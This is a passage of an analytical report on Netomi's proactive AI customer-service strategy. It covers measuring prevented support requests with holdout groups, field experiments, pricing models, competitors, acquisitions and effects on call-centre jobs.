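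The decision rule can create this inequality without anyone intending it. If helping a frequent flyer is worth $40 to the airline instead of $12, the threshold for messaging that person falls from 23% to about 8%. If helping someone who rarely flies is worth $3, the threshold rises to 58%. The airline would then warn the frequent flyer about a doubtful connection and leave the other passenger to find out at the gate. It could avoid this by using the same value of *B* for everyone when the problem is its own fault, and considering loyalty only for extras such as upgrades.

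Laws on personalized prices cover only part of this. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalized a price. That duty does not extend to passenger transport or gambling, where Netomi has customers. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, but it exempts insurers, among others. Both laws are mainly about the price of a purchase, so they probably don't cover a voucher that an airline sends to one delayed passenger but not another.

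Discrimination law still applies. US airlines may not discriminate by race, national origin, religion or sex, and state laws generally bar insurers from discriminating unfairly between policyholders with the same risk. A violation would be hard to prove if nobody outside the company could see who had received an offer. A company using customer value in this way would need to record both the offers it made and those it didn't, and compare them across groups of customers.

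## How to tell whether a support request was prevented

In its funding announcement, Netomi criticizes competitors whose value is measured in "conversations handled, not problems prevented". Prevented requests are harder to count than conversations because they leave no record, and Netomi has not published a count or a method for producing one.

A prevented request is one that a customer would have made but didn't because the company intervened. No company can observe what the same person would do both with and without the intervention, and a customer might have other reasons for not opening a ticket. Suppose an online shop knows that a parcel will arrive late.

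| What the customer does | Ticket this week | What happened to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a warning with a new delivery date and no longer needs to ask | No | Prevented |
| Looks for the chat, lands on a help page and finds the date there | No | Deflected |
| Reads "please allow five more days" and writes next week | No | Postponed |
| Can't find a way to reach the shop and gives up | No | Abandoned |
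| Doesn't mind the delay and would never have asked | No | There was none |

Deflection can be good for both the customer and the shop, since a clear help page is quicker than a phone call. But the customer still had a question and had to look for the answer. Abandonment saves the shop as much money as prevention in the short run, but the shop may lose the customer.

### Why a fall in tickets is not enough

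A drop in support tickets after a shop starts sending warnings doesn't prove that the warnings caused it. A shop that starts in January will probably get fewer tickets than in December anyway, because it ships fewer parcels after Christmas. It may also have changed its delivery company or moved the "contact us" button that month. Comparing customers who got a warning with those who didn't is also unreliable if the shop warned only people who use its app, since they may be less likely to call in the first place.

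Some measures can improve without any change in how many people need help. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test of a conversational assistant in which 1,346 users had a new version and 1,328 had the old one. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the rate of actual handoffs hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. Anyone looking only at the assistant's replies could have concluded that far fewer people needed an employee.

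### A worked example with a holdout group

A holdout group avoids most of these problems. The shop picks some customers at random and doesn't send them the warning. The random choice means both groups should contain about the same mix of patient and impatient people, and both go through the same Christmas rush. If the groups are large and the warned customers contact the shop much less, the warning is almost certainly the reason.

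Take 100,000 customers with a delayed order. The shop warns 90,000 of them and holds out 10,000. Of the warned customers, 24% get in touch, compared with 30% of the holdout group. The number of contacts prevented is

(30% − 24%) × 90,000 = 5,400

If each contact costs the shop $12 and each warning $0.10, the saving is

5,400 × $12 − 90,000 × $0.10 = $55,800

These figures are invented, but groups of this size would give a fairly precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4,600 to 6,200 prevented contacts, or a saving of $46,000 to $66,000.

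Without the holdout group, the shop might credit the warning for all 68,400 warned customers who never got in touch. That would overstate the effect almost 13 times, because about 63,000 would have stayed silent anyway. The 5,400 is also a net figure. The warning may have prompted a few customers to ask about the delay who otherwise wouldn't have, in which case it prevented more than 5,400 contacts.

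Holding out the other 10,000 customers to learn whether the warnings work also costs the shop about $6,200. Warning them would have cost $1,000 in messages and prevented about 600 more contacts, saving $7,200. An airline shouldn't withhold notices of cancelled flights, since the holdout group would turn up at the airport. It could instead send everyone the notice and add a rebooking offer for a random half.

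A holdout group shows that the warning reduced contacts, but hiding the phone number would also reduce them, so the shop also needs to compare refunds, cancelled orders and lost customers between the groups. It should ask some of the customers who didn't make contact whether they got what they needed. It should also count contacts by phone, email and chat together, for long enough to include those that were only postponed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of the chats it studied at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform owned by Alibaba, led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. A test that stopped after a day or two would miss many of those.

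### Two experiments with opposite results

Proactive help reduced the number of questions customers asked a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power over the internet. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* (Retana, Forman and Wu, 2016) analyses a field experiment the provider ran in 2011. Of 2,673 new customers, 366 received guidance on how to use the basic features. They asked 19.55% fewer questions in their first week than the others, and the guidance halved the number who left in that week.

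The effects faded within a week, which is consistent with prevention. If the guidance had only postponed questions, the guided customers should have asked more than the others later on. However, customers may have asked some questions during the guidance itself, where they wouldn't count as support requests. The guided customers also used 46.57% more of the service over eight months, which may have been worth more to the provider than avoiding the questions.

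Proactive contact went badly at a South American mobile phone company. For *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) worked with the company to select 64,147 customers who would have saved money on a larger plan. The company phoned a randomly chosen 54,089 of them, recommended a larger plan and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not call the other 10,058.

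Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the first group left the company, compared with 6.4% in the holdout group. The company therefore lost roughly 1,900 more customers than it would have without the campaign, even though the recommended plan would have lowered their bills.

Only 828 people accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left. Comparing just these customers with the holdout group would have made the campaign look like a success, but the comparison is unfair because people who were already thinking of leaving had little reason to accept. A company could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent's messages by counting only the customers who clicked on them.

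Ascarza and her co-authors give two explanations. The call may have made customers realize how easy it was to switch. Even among those who turned down the offer, 8.18% changed plans, compared with 6.54% of the holdout group. The call may also have drawn attention to how much customers were spending, which Ascarza calls "a wake-up call" in Columbia Business School's *Some customers are best left alone*. Departures increased by 4.8 percentage points among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month, and by 2.7 points among those with steadier spending.

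Contact alone was probably not the problem. Around the same time, the company texted another group of customers, offering a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month contract. Among those who declined, 0.54% left, compared with 0.41% of a holdout group, a difference small enough to be chance. But a text is less intrusive than a call, and the comparison is weaker because it leaves out the customers who accepted.

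The phone experiment measured departures, not support requests, but customers who leave also stop opening tickets. A company that counts only tickets can therefore mistake a campaign that drives people away for successful prevention.

The results were most likely opposite because the customers were in different situations when the companies contacted them. The cloud customers had just signed up and were trying to get something working. The guidance helped them do it, and it helped most when they had the least experience of the provider. The phone customers already had a working service, and the call gave them a reason to reconsider it. A warning about a late parcel resembles the cloud provider's guidance, while a message suggesting a different insurance policy is more like the phone company's call.

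The help also has to suit the person. *Customer Education in the Digital Age* (2023), which combines a financial company's customer data with an experiment, found that people reacted well to instruction adapted to their abilities, while instruction that wasn't adapted made them feel negatively about the technology it was meant to explain.

A company can also predict a problem correctly and send a message that almost nobody uses. The Dutch benefits agency UWV emailed 6,747 people whom its software had flagged as likely to be overpaid and have to pay some money back. The predictions were reasonably accurate, according to *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (2019), but only 294 people clicked on the links, and the number of repayments didn't fall. The timing may have been wrong or the email unclear. One person involved said that customers made almost no mistakes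 on the income form after someone had talked them through it. If that is right, an AI agent that could explain the form might work better than an email with links, but the agency didn't test this.

### What recent experiments with AI have tested

Searches up to early December 2026 found no randomized experiment from 2025 or 2026 on whether an AI agent prevents support requests. The closest is the Taobao study, which appeared in May 2026 but used an experiment from August 2024. It covered 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled standard requests under the supervision of 302 workers, while the other 345 answered every chat themselves.

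The AI agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. Customers rated the chats it was allowed to handle much lower. The workers paid more attention to their other chats, and overall service became faster without a material change in quality. Fewer than 10% of chats were simple enough for the AI agent at the time, and today's models could probably handle more. But all of these customers had already asked for help, so the experiment did not test prevention.

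Software described as proactive may not prevent requests. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, an AI agent that ByteDance's cloud division had used for more than ten months. Vigil answers customers' questions without being prompted, but only after a customer has opened a ticket and a human analyst has joined the conversation.

### How early service shortens the queue

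A company can also benefit from knowing which customers will need help, even if it doesn't prevent any requests. *Proactive Customer Service* (Delana, Savva and Tezcan, 2021) models a service that contacts some customers early, when its staff are idle. The total work stays the same, but some of it moves from busy periods to quiet ones.

In the basic model, one employee serves customers who arrive at random. Some customers are "flexible", meaning the company knows they will need help and they have agreed to take a call at any time. Whenever the queue is empty, the employee calls one of them. Flexible customers who don't get a call in time join the queue like everyone else. Serving flexible customers in quiet moments keeps them from joining the queue later, when it is long, so waits get shorter even for customers who aren't flexible.

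The average time customers spend in the queue and with the employee falls by a fraction of approximately

ρ × (1 − ρᵏ)

Here ρ is the share of the time the employee would be busy, and *k* is the average number of flexible customers the company would know about at any moment if it didn't call them early. In one example, the employee is busy 87.5% of the time and all customers are flexible, which makes *k* 4.375 and the reduction about 39%. If a call takes four minutes on average, the time falls from 32 minutes to just under 20. If only half the customers are flexible, the time falls by 22%, to about 25 minutes, which is more than half of the benefit of all customers being flexible.

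It is difficult to get customers to agree to be flexible, since they have to be ready for a call at any moment. Suppose that this is a $2 nuisance, and that agreeing saves the customer $1.50 worth of waiting and saves everyone else a total of $3 worth. Each customer would refuse, although each would be $2.50 better off if everyone agreed. With these invented numbers, a $1 voucher for agreeing would be enough to change their minds. Delana and colleagues found cases in their model where no customer chooses to be flexible, even though it would be best if all of them did. Shorter waits also attract more customers, which makes the queue longer again.

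Wrong predictions add work because the employee spends time on people who would never have called. In the model, a service can tolerate some wrong predictions, and in certain cases a busier service can tolerate more because it has more to gain from a shorter queue.

All of this applies to human staff. An AI agent that can talk to thousands of people at once has no such queue, but the employees who take over its hardest cases do, especially after a storm. Holdout groups also have a limit under this model. If early calls shorten the queue for everyone, the holdout group waits less too, so comparing the two groups' waiting times would miss much of the benefit.

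### When prevention saves money

The $55,800 in the delayed-order example is a saving only if the shop spends less on staff or gets something useful from the time saved. If each of the 5,400 contacts would have taken ten minutes, the warnings freed 900 hours of work. If the same employees are on shift anyway, the shop pays the same wages plus $9,000 for the warnings.

To save money, the company has to cut overtime, leave vacancies open or buy fewer hours from an outside call centre. It can instead use the 900 hours for other work, such as answering the remaining customers sooner. Prevention is worth most at the busiest times, because companies often hire for the peak. A warning that prevents a thousand calls on the Monday before Christmas may mean the company needs one fewer shift, but it may save nothing if those calls would have been spread over a quiet month.

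The result also depends heavily on what a contact costs. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call to a human costs $2 to $10 and predicts that AI agents will cost pennies.

| Cost per contact | Saving from 5,400 prevented contacts, less $9,000 for warnings |
|---|---|
| $12 | $55,800 |
| $10 | $45,000 |
| $5 | $18,000 |
| $2 | $1,800 |
| $0.50 | −$6,300 |

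If answering a contact costs less than about $1.67, the warnings cost more than they save. This complicates Netomi's plan, because clients save less by preventing requests as its AI agents get better and cheaper at answering them. The case for prevention would then depend more on sparing customers trouble and keeping their business, which are harder to value in dollars.

In *Netomi raises $110 million as Accenture and Adobe bet on AI*, Mehta asks why companies spend $500 billion on people to answer calls, emails and chats. The article gives no source for the figure. Even if it is right, it covers all of this work, not just the part that software could prevent. The warnings in the example prevented a fifth of contacts. The same share of $500 billion would be $100 billion, but few requests are as easy to foresee as a question about a late parcel.

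Accenture describes the benefit differently, as "an intelligent extension of the human agents" that frees them for complex work. The Taobao experiment gives this some support, since workers paid more attention to the chats they still handled themselves. But a company that keeps the same employees and gives them harder cases doesn't reduce its wage bill. Mehta's saving and Accenture's better service can both be real, but a client can't count the same hour of freed employee time as both.

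### What is happening to support jobs

Global call centre employment is falling. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread.

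AI is a plausible cause. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs. After ChatGPT came out, they stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing, so a general slowdown in office work can't explain the difference. But something else specific to call centres could, such as weaker demand after the pandemic. The large operator TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%. Neither company has shown that AI produced savings on that scale.

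The Philippines, one of the main countries for outsourced support, is still adding jobs. Contact centres and related business services there gained about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). That article and *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) both report a total of 1.68 million workers. This is consistent with Revelio Labs, since jobs can move to the Philippines while the worldwide number falls. AI may even help them move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that better translation makes it easier to hire people in other countries.

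J.C. Punongbayan, who wrote the Straits Times article, points out that hiring might have been stronger without AI. Nobody can see how many people the industry would have employed otherwise, which is the same problem as with falling tickets. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service jobs to keep declining until 2034, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025). The LessWrong post mentions several companies that dismissed call centre workers and soon rehired them, so some of the early cuts went further than the technology allowed.

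People who lose these jobs rarely move up to the more complex work that Accenture describes. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who moved to another job in middle-income countries went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Accenture is talking about employees who stay, and their work may well become more interesting, but a company that prevents many requests will probably need fewer employees to handle them.

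None of these figures shows how many jobs disappeared because software prevented requests rather than answered them. Comparing customers with a holdout group couldn't show it either, because the same employees serve both groups. A company with many support centres could introduce proactive support for customers of half the centres, chosen at random, and compare how many staff hours the two sets of centres needed a year later.

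## Netomi's case against its competitors

Netomi wants to prevent support requests, and says its competitors' business models depend on them. Forrester's *The Tightrope Walkers* counts more than 650 suppliers of conversational AI, software that talks with customers by chat or phone. The research firm included Netomi among the 14 suppliers it assessed for its spring 2026 comparison, but the three leaders were NiCE Cognigy, Kore.ai and Omilia, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Forrester Wave for Conversational AI Platforms, Customer Service 2026*.

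The competitors fall into three groups:

- Specialist start-ups such as Sierra, Decagon and Ada sell AI agents as their main product.
- Suppliers of support software, such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Intercom, already store their clients' tickets and customer records and have added AI agents. Intercom now calls itself Fin, after its agent.
- Contact-centre companies such as NiCE and Genesys supply the systems that route calls to employees, and now automate some of the calls as well.

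The table gives annual recurring revenue, which is what a company's current contracts bring in over a year.

| Company | Latest deal | Value of the company | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Raising $1.75 billion, November 2026 | $30 billion | Over $400 million, October 2026 |
| Decagon | Raised $250 million, January 2026 | $4.5 billion | About $35 million, undated estimate |
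| Fin (formerly Intercom) | Agreed sale to Salesforce, June 2026 | $3.6 billion | Over $100 million for the AI agent, by April 2026 |
| Salesforce | Buying Fin | Listed company | $1.2 billion for its Agentforce software, early 2026 |
| Netomi | Raised $110 million, April 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The figures for Sierra come from *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sierra's valuation tripled in 14 months, from $10 billion in September 2025 to $30 billion. Articles about Netomi's round in April still gave the older figure. Salesforce (2026) published the price for Fin and the revenue of Agentforce, which also does work outside customer service.

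Sacra's estimate of Decagon's revenue is probably too low by now, since the same profile lists Sierra's revenue at about $150 million, well under half of what Sierra now reports. If the Decagon estimate were right, investors would have valued the company at almost 130 times its revenue, compared with 75 times for Sierra. Even GetLatka's doubtful figure of $46.6 million for Netomi would be less than an eighth of Sierra's revenue. The table omits Ada, Zendesk, NiCE and Genesys for lack of comparable figures.

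### What clients pay for

Suppliers can charge for customer service software in several ways:

- *Per seat*: a fee for each employee who uses the software.
- *Per conversation*: a fee for each conversation the AI agent handles, whether or not it solves the problem.
- *Per resolution*: a fee only when the agent solves the problem, as the contract defines it.
- *Per prevented problem*: a fee for each request that customers would otherwise have made.

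Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, according to both Sacra's profile and Mitchell's *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (2026). Intercom says that Fin resolves almost two million queries a week and brings in more than $100 million a year (Sacra, *Netomi Must Prove Superior ROI*). That works out to roughly a dollar per resolution, consistent with the stated price. Clients that use Intercom's help desk also pay for seats.

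Sierra and Decagon negotiate each contract privately. *Decagon vs Sierra* (2026), by their competitor Retell AI, confirms that neither publishes a price list. Sierra charges for outcomes such as a solved problem or a paid insurance claim, according to Stanciuc. Sacra's *Sierra's Per-Resolved Conversation Pricing* also describes contracts that charge per conversation. Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* puts Sierra's price at about $1.50 per resolution and says Decagon charges nothing when its agent escalates a case. Ada also charges per resolution, according to Sacra's *Ada's Per Resolution Pricing Model*.

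These prices are hard to compare because suppliers define "resolution" differently. Mitchell lists four definitions, including one from Crescendo, a start-up that launched in 2024.

| Supplier | Price per resolution | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | The customer confirms, or leaves without asking for a human within 24 hours |
| Zendesk | $1.50 | The customer doesn't get in touch again within 72 hours |
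| Crescendo | $1.50 (typical) | The ticket closes and the customer became more satisfied during the conversation |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | The customer says the problem is solved |

A passenger who gives up on the chat and books with another airline could count as a resolution at Fin and Zendesk, but not at Salesforce. Many contact centres wait 30 days before counting a case as solved. In the Taobao experiment, many customers came back about the same issue within a week, so a limit of one to three days probably misses many unsolved problems. If a quarter of the resolutions a client paid Fin for left the problem unsolved, the real price would be $1.32 per solved problem ($0.99 ÷ 0.75).

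Mitchell also cites an HFS Research finding that 76% of large companies buying such software are open to paying for outcomes, but only 5% had a contract to do so in July 2026. Most clients therefore pay in other ways, such as per seat, per call minute or per action the agent takes.

Netomi's one published price is $100,000 for a one-month trial, listed in AWS Marketplace's *Netomi Agentic AI for Customer Experience*. The fee covers setting up the software and connecting it to the client's systems, and doesn't depend on how many requests the agent handles. The same money would buy about 101,000 resolutions at Fin's price, so the trial makes sense only for large companies. After the trial, Netomi negotiates a private price, which depends on the scope of the deployment, the number of channels and the volume of automation, according to Sacra.

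### Do competitors gain when problems persist?

In its funding announcement, Netomi wrote of its competitors that "Their revenue grows when customer issues persist" and called this a "friction-dependent model". Netomi implied that these companies have no reason to prevent problems, while it does.

A hypothetical online shop shows how far this is true. The shop gets 10,000 requests a month, and its AI agent resolves 70% of them. Warning customers about late parcels then prevents 2,000 requests. The AI supplier's monthly revenue from the shop depends on how it charges.

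| Charge | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per seat, 70 employees | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| $0.70 per conversation | $7,000 | $5,600 |
| $1 per resolution | $7,000 | $5,600 |
| $1 per prevented problem | $0 | $2,000 |

A supplier that charges per conversation or per resolution loses $1,400 a month. The one that charges per resolution may lose more, because the requests a company can foresee are often simple ones that the agent would have resolved. If the agent would have resolved all 2,000, revenue under per-resolution pricing would fall to $5,000. Simple requests are also the most profitable under a flat fee, since they require the least work from the agent. A supplier that charges per seat loses nothing at first, but the shop may later need fewer employees and so fewer seats.

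So Netomi is right that its competitors earn more when customers have more problems, but its case is weaker for problems that persist. A supplier that charges per resolution earns nothing from an unsolved problem, so it does best when customers have many problems and its agent solves each one quickly. If a resolution is defined loosely, though, a persistent problem can still bring in money. For example, a Zendesk customer who comes back with the same problem on the fourth day could lead to two charges.

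A supplier may still have a reason to prevent problems, because the client can switch to another supplier. The shop would probably be glad to pay $5,600 instead of $7,000 and have happier customers. The lower revenue is worth it to the supplier if

chance of renewal with prevention × $5,600 > chance of renewal without it × $7,000

Prevention therefore has to make renewal at least 25% more likely, for example by raising the chance from 70% to 87.5%. If the chance is already above 80%, no increase can make up for the loss. By this calculation, a supplier has a good reason to prevent problems when it is new and could easily lose the client, but not when it is established and hard to replace. AI agents become harder to replace as a client connects them to more channels and systems, so competition only weakens Netomi's argument.

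Some competitors are also moving towards prevention. NiCE already sells software for contacting customers proactively, and Sacra expects suppliers to start charging for the outcomes of contacts they initiate.

Netomi's own pricing is the larger problem for the argument. If its fees rise with the volume of automation, as Sacra reports, Netomi also earns less when customers have fewer problems. Sacra says that usage drives Netomi's growth within existing clients, and that the software recommends new topics to automate. If Netomi counts proactive warnings as automation and charges for them, it would earn more by sending warnings that nobody needs. The contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it charges for warnings.

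A fixed yearly fee would fit Netomi's argument better. Each prevented request would save Netomi the cost of running the language models, without reducing its income. But Netomi would also save money when customers gave up on the agent.

Charging per prevented problem would fit best, but Netomi and the client would have to agree on how many requests were prevented, which requires a holdout group. Ian Jacobs, whom Mitchell quotes, asks how a supplier could price the work of an agent that notices signs that a customer may leave and intervenes.

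The fee would also have to be low. A client has little reason to pay more than about a dollar to prevent a request that Fin would resolve for $0.99, unless it also values sparing the customer the trouble. Preventing a request that an employee would have handled is worth more, since Sacra estimates that this costs $10 to $15 per request. But those are often the unusual requests that software is least likely to foresee.

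The argument about incentives is therefore a good reason to read any supplier's contract carefully. It favours Netomi only if Netomi charges in a way that its competitors don't.

### Will the orchestration layer keep its value?

Netomi's other argument is about technology. In *Netomi raises $110 million as Accenture and Adobe bet on AI*, Mehta says that language models "democratized just raw intelligence" and that Netomi does the same for context. The article describes this as a bet on the orchestration layer, the software that puts models to work in a client's systems. If every supplier can buy equally good models, that software is what sets one supplier apart from another.

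Netomi uses models from several developers, which is some evidence that the models are interchangeable, at least after testing. But Intercom trained its own model, Apex, for customer support. Salesforce, which is buying Intercom and has an interest in praising it, says Apex resolves more cases than the best models on general sale. If that is right, a supplier with millions of support conversations to train on may have an advantage that Netomi can't buy from OpenAI or Google.

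Even if the models are interchangeable, the orchestration layer keeps its value only if it is hard to copy. Netomi's layer may be better than its competitors', but the idea is common. Forrester says all 14 suppliers it assessed have tools that show what the AI did and why. Most also let clients combine fixed rules with decisions the model makes freely. Decagon's clients describe a procedure in ordinary language and its software turns that into code, much as Netomi's clients write rules in plain English. In February 2026, Ada launched a single reasoning engine for all channels, including voice.

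Crescendo takes the opposite approach, giving the model instructions, documents, tools and policies but no workflows or decision trees. Mitchell reports that Crescendo had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue by April 2026, about two years after its launch. If models become reliable enough to work this way, much of a detailed orchestration layer will be unnecessary. The checks on what an agent may do would probably stay useful longer, since they improved GPT-5.2's results in Reddy and colleagues' airline tests.

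Software suppliers can also bundle an orchestration layer with products their clients already use. Sacra's *CRM Bundles Reduce Orchestration Incentive* points out that clients can buy the AI from the same salesperson, under the same contract, and switch it on in a familiar program. Zendesk, which has about 80,000 customers, bought the AI agent company Forethought in March 2026 and moved advanced agent features into its mainstream plans in May.

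An agent bundled with a company's existing software can win even if it is worse than Netomi's. Suppose a company gets a million requests a year, and the bundled agent resolves 650,000 of them at no extra charge, while Netomi's would resolve 720,000. If the company saves $10 on each case that doesn't reach an employee, the extra 70,000 resolutions are worth $700,000 a year. Netomi's agent would have to cost less than that, including installation. It would have a better chance where mistakes are expensive, because the company might then pay for accuracy as well as for the number of resolutions.

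Model developers are another threat. Sacra's *Vendors Moving Up Stack Threaten Netomi* warns that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could build more of the orchestration into their own products. Netomi would then be buying models from its competitors. Google already sells conversational AI to customer service departments. Bret Taylor, who leads Sierra, also chairs OpenAI's board. There is no sign that OpenAI has treated Netomi worse because of this. Netomi could protect itself from a supplier by moving its work to other models, but the ability to switch models also makes it easier for new competitors to start.

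### Neutrality and regulated industries

Netomi's main reply to bundling is that its software works across vendors. It connects to Salesforce, Zendesk, ServiceNow, NiCE, Genesys and Amazon Connect, so a company that uses several of these can have one AI agent for all of them. For example, an insurer that has taken over two others might well have three ticket systems that could take years to replace, and an agent that works in only one of them would be little help.

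Decagon and Fin, like Netomi, can run on top of other companies' help desks, according to Sacra's *Decagon vs Full Stack Agents*. Netomi's *The world’s most proven enterprise AI* names Salesforce Ventures among the company's backers, and Accenture and Adobe now own shares too. These stakes don't give Salesforce or the others control. Netomi is neutral in that it has no help desk of its own to sell, which is useful to a client but doesn't make Netomi independent of every company that has one.

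Salesforce's purchase of Fin could strengthen Netomi's case. Companies that use Fin's agent with Zendesk's help desk would depend on Zendesk's largest competitor for their AI. Some may look for an agent from a supplier that doesn't sell help desks.

Forrester gave Sierra top marks for its agent technology but only one out of five for connecting to older systems, which are common at airlines and insurers. That may give Netomi another opening, since it has worked with such companies for years, but Mitchell names Intercom, Kore.ai and Yellow.ai as the strong suppliers in this area. Forrester instead praised Netomi's "superior capabilities for managing customer data" to personalize conversations. This is some of the best independent support for Netomi's plan, because an agent that acts before customers ask has to know a lot about them.

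Netomi also points to its experience in regulated industries. Mehta told VentureBeat that large companies underestimate the risk of using platforms that haven't been tested enough in the field. Netomi has certifications for information security and card payments, among others, but Sacra describes these as standard requirements. A supplier may not reach negotiations without them, but they don't set Netomi apart from other candidates.

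Sierra is much younger than Netomi but has caught up in at least some of these industries. The insurer Guardian recently gave it a million dental calls a year to handle, about half the nearly two million requests Netomi processes for a dental insurer. Sierra's agents can take card payments, and the company says almost half of the 50 largest US companies are customers. Its founders claim that some of the oldest and most regulated companies are adopting AI fastest.

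Forrester is more cautious. It sees "zero appetite" for fully autonomous applications and says many organizations struggle to launch even a simple AI agent that answers common questions. Netomi's authority matrix, which limits what an agent may do alone, suits cautious clients. But most of the other suppliers in Forrester's comparison also let clients decide how much freedom to give an agent. Netomi's experience is probably a much bigger advantage over start-ups with few clients than over Sierra or NiCE.

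### What the acquisitions show

On 24 November 2026, Automation Anywhere announced that it had completed its purchase of Boost.ai for an undisclosed price, as Dina (2026) reports in *The AI agent wars are about to become the AI execution wars*. Automation Anywhere makes software that automates office tasks across a company's systems, and Boost.ai makes chat and voice agents for regulated industries. In the companies' example, a bank customer reports a lost card to Boost.ai's agent. Automation Anywhere's software then blocks the card, orders a new one, texts the customer a reference number and records each step.

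The purchase supports Netomi's view that a good conversation is worth little if the software can't finish the work. It also shows that a competitor can buy the capability it lacks. Automation Anywhere now offers a similar combination to Netomi's and has more than 4,000 customers to sell it to. The two parts may not work well together, though, since Mitchell notes that buying a capability is easier than integrating it.

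Several other competitors have also grown through acquisitions. NiCE bought Cognigy, one of Forrester's three leaders, and SoundHound bought Amelia, Interactions and LivePerson. Sierra made three acquisitions in the first four months of 2026. In June, Salesforce expected to complete its purchase of Fin between November 2026 and January 2027. ServiceNow denied reports in October that it was interested in buying Decagon, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon* (2026).

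Mitchell attributes the trend to large companies that want fewer suppliers and closer integration. That is bad for Netomi, which asks them to add a supplier, but each acquisition also leaves fewer independent options for clients that don't want to depend on Salesforce or Zendesk. Someone could also buy Netomi, and it might not stay neutral if the buyer sold a help desk. A client that chooses Netomi for its neutrality would do well to ask for the right to end the contract if the company is sold.

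### What $110 million can buy

Sierra's November round was 16 times the size of Netomi's. Sierra also raised $350 million in September 2025 and $950 million in May 2026, for a total of more than $3 billion in 14 months. Decagon's $250 million round was a little over twice the size of Netomi's.

For a company of Netomi's size, $110 million is still a lot. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the money would pay for almost 150 more people for three years, nearly doubling the staff of about 170 that Dastin and Babu reported. If half of the new employees worked on deployments in teams of five, and each deployment took six months, they could complete about 30 a year, before counting any help from Accenture. These assumptions are all rough.

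Netomi doesn't need a large share of the market to do well. Fifty clients with two million requests a year each would bring in $100 million a year at an average of $1 per request. There are enough airlines, insurers, banks and media companies with that many requests.

Netomi could not win a price war. Fin resolves around 100 million queries a year, and at that volume a discount of $1 per resolution would use up the whole $110 million in just over a year. Salesforce takes in $110 million from Agentforce about every 33 days. Netomi also could not outspend these companies on research. If rearranging web pages to prevent requests works, Sierra and Salesforce could afford to put far more engineers on their own versions. Netomi's best chance is to get the software working at several large clients first, and to have measured results from them by the time the others catch up.
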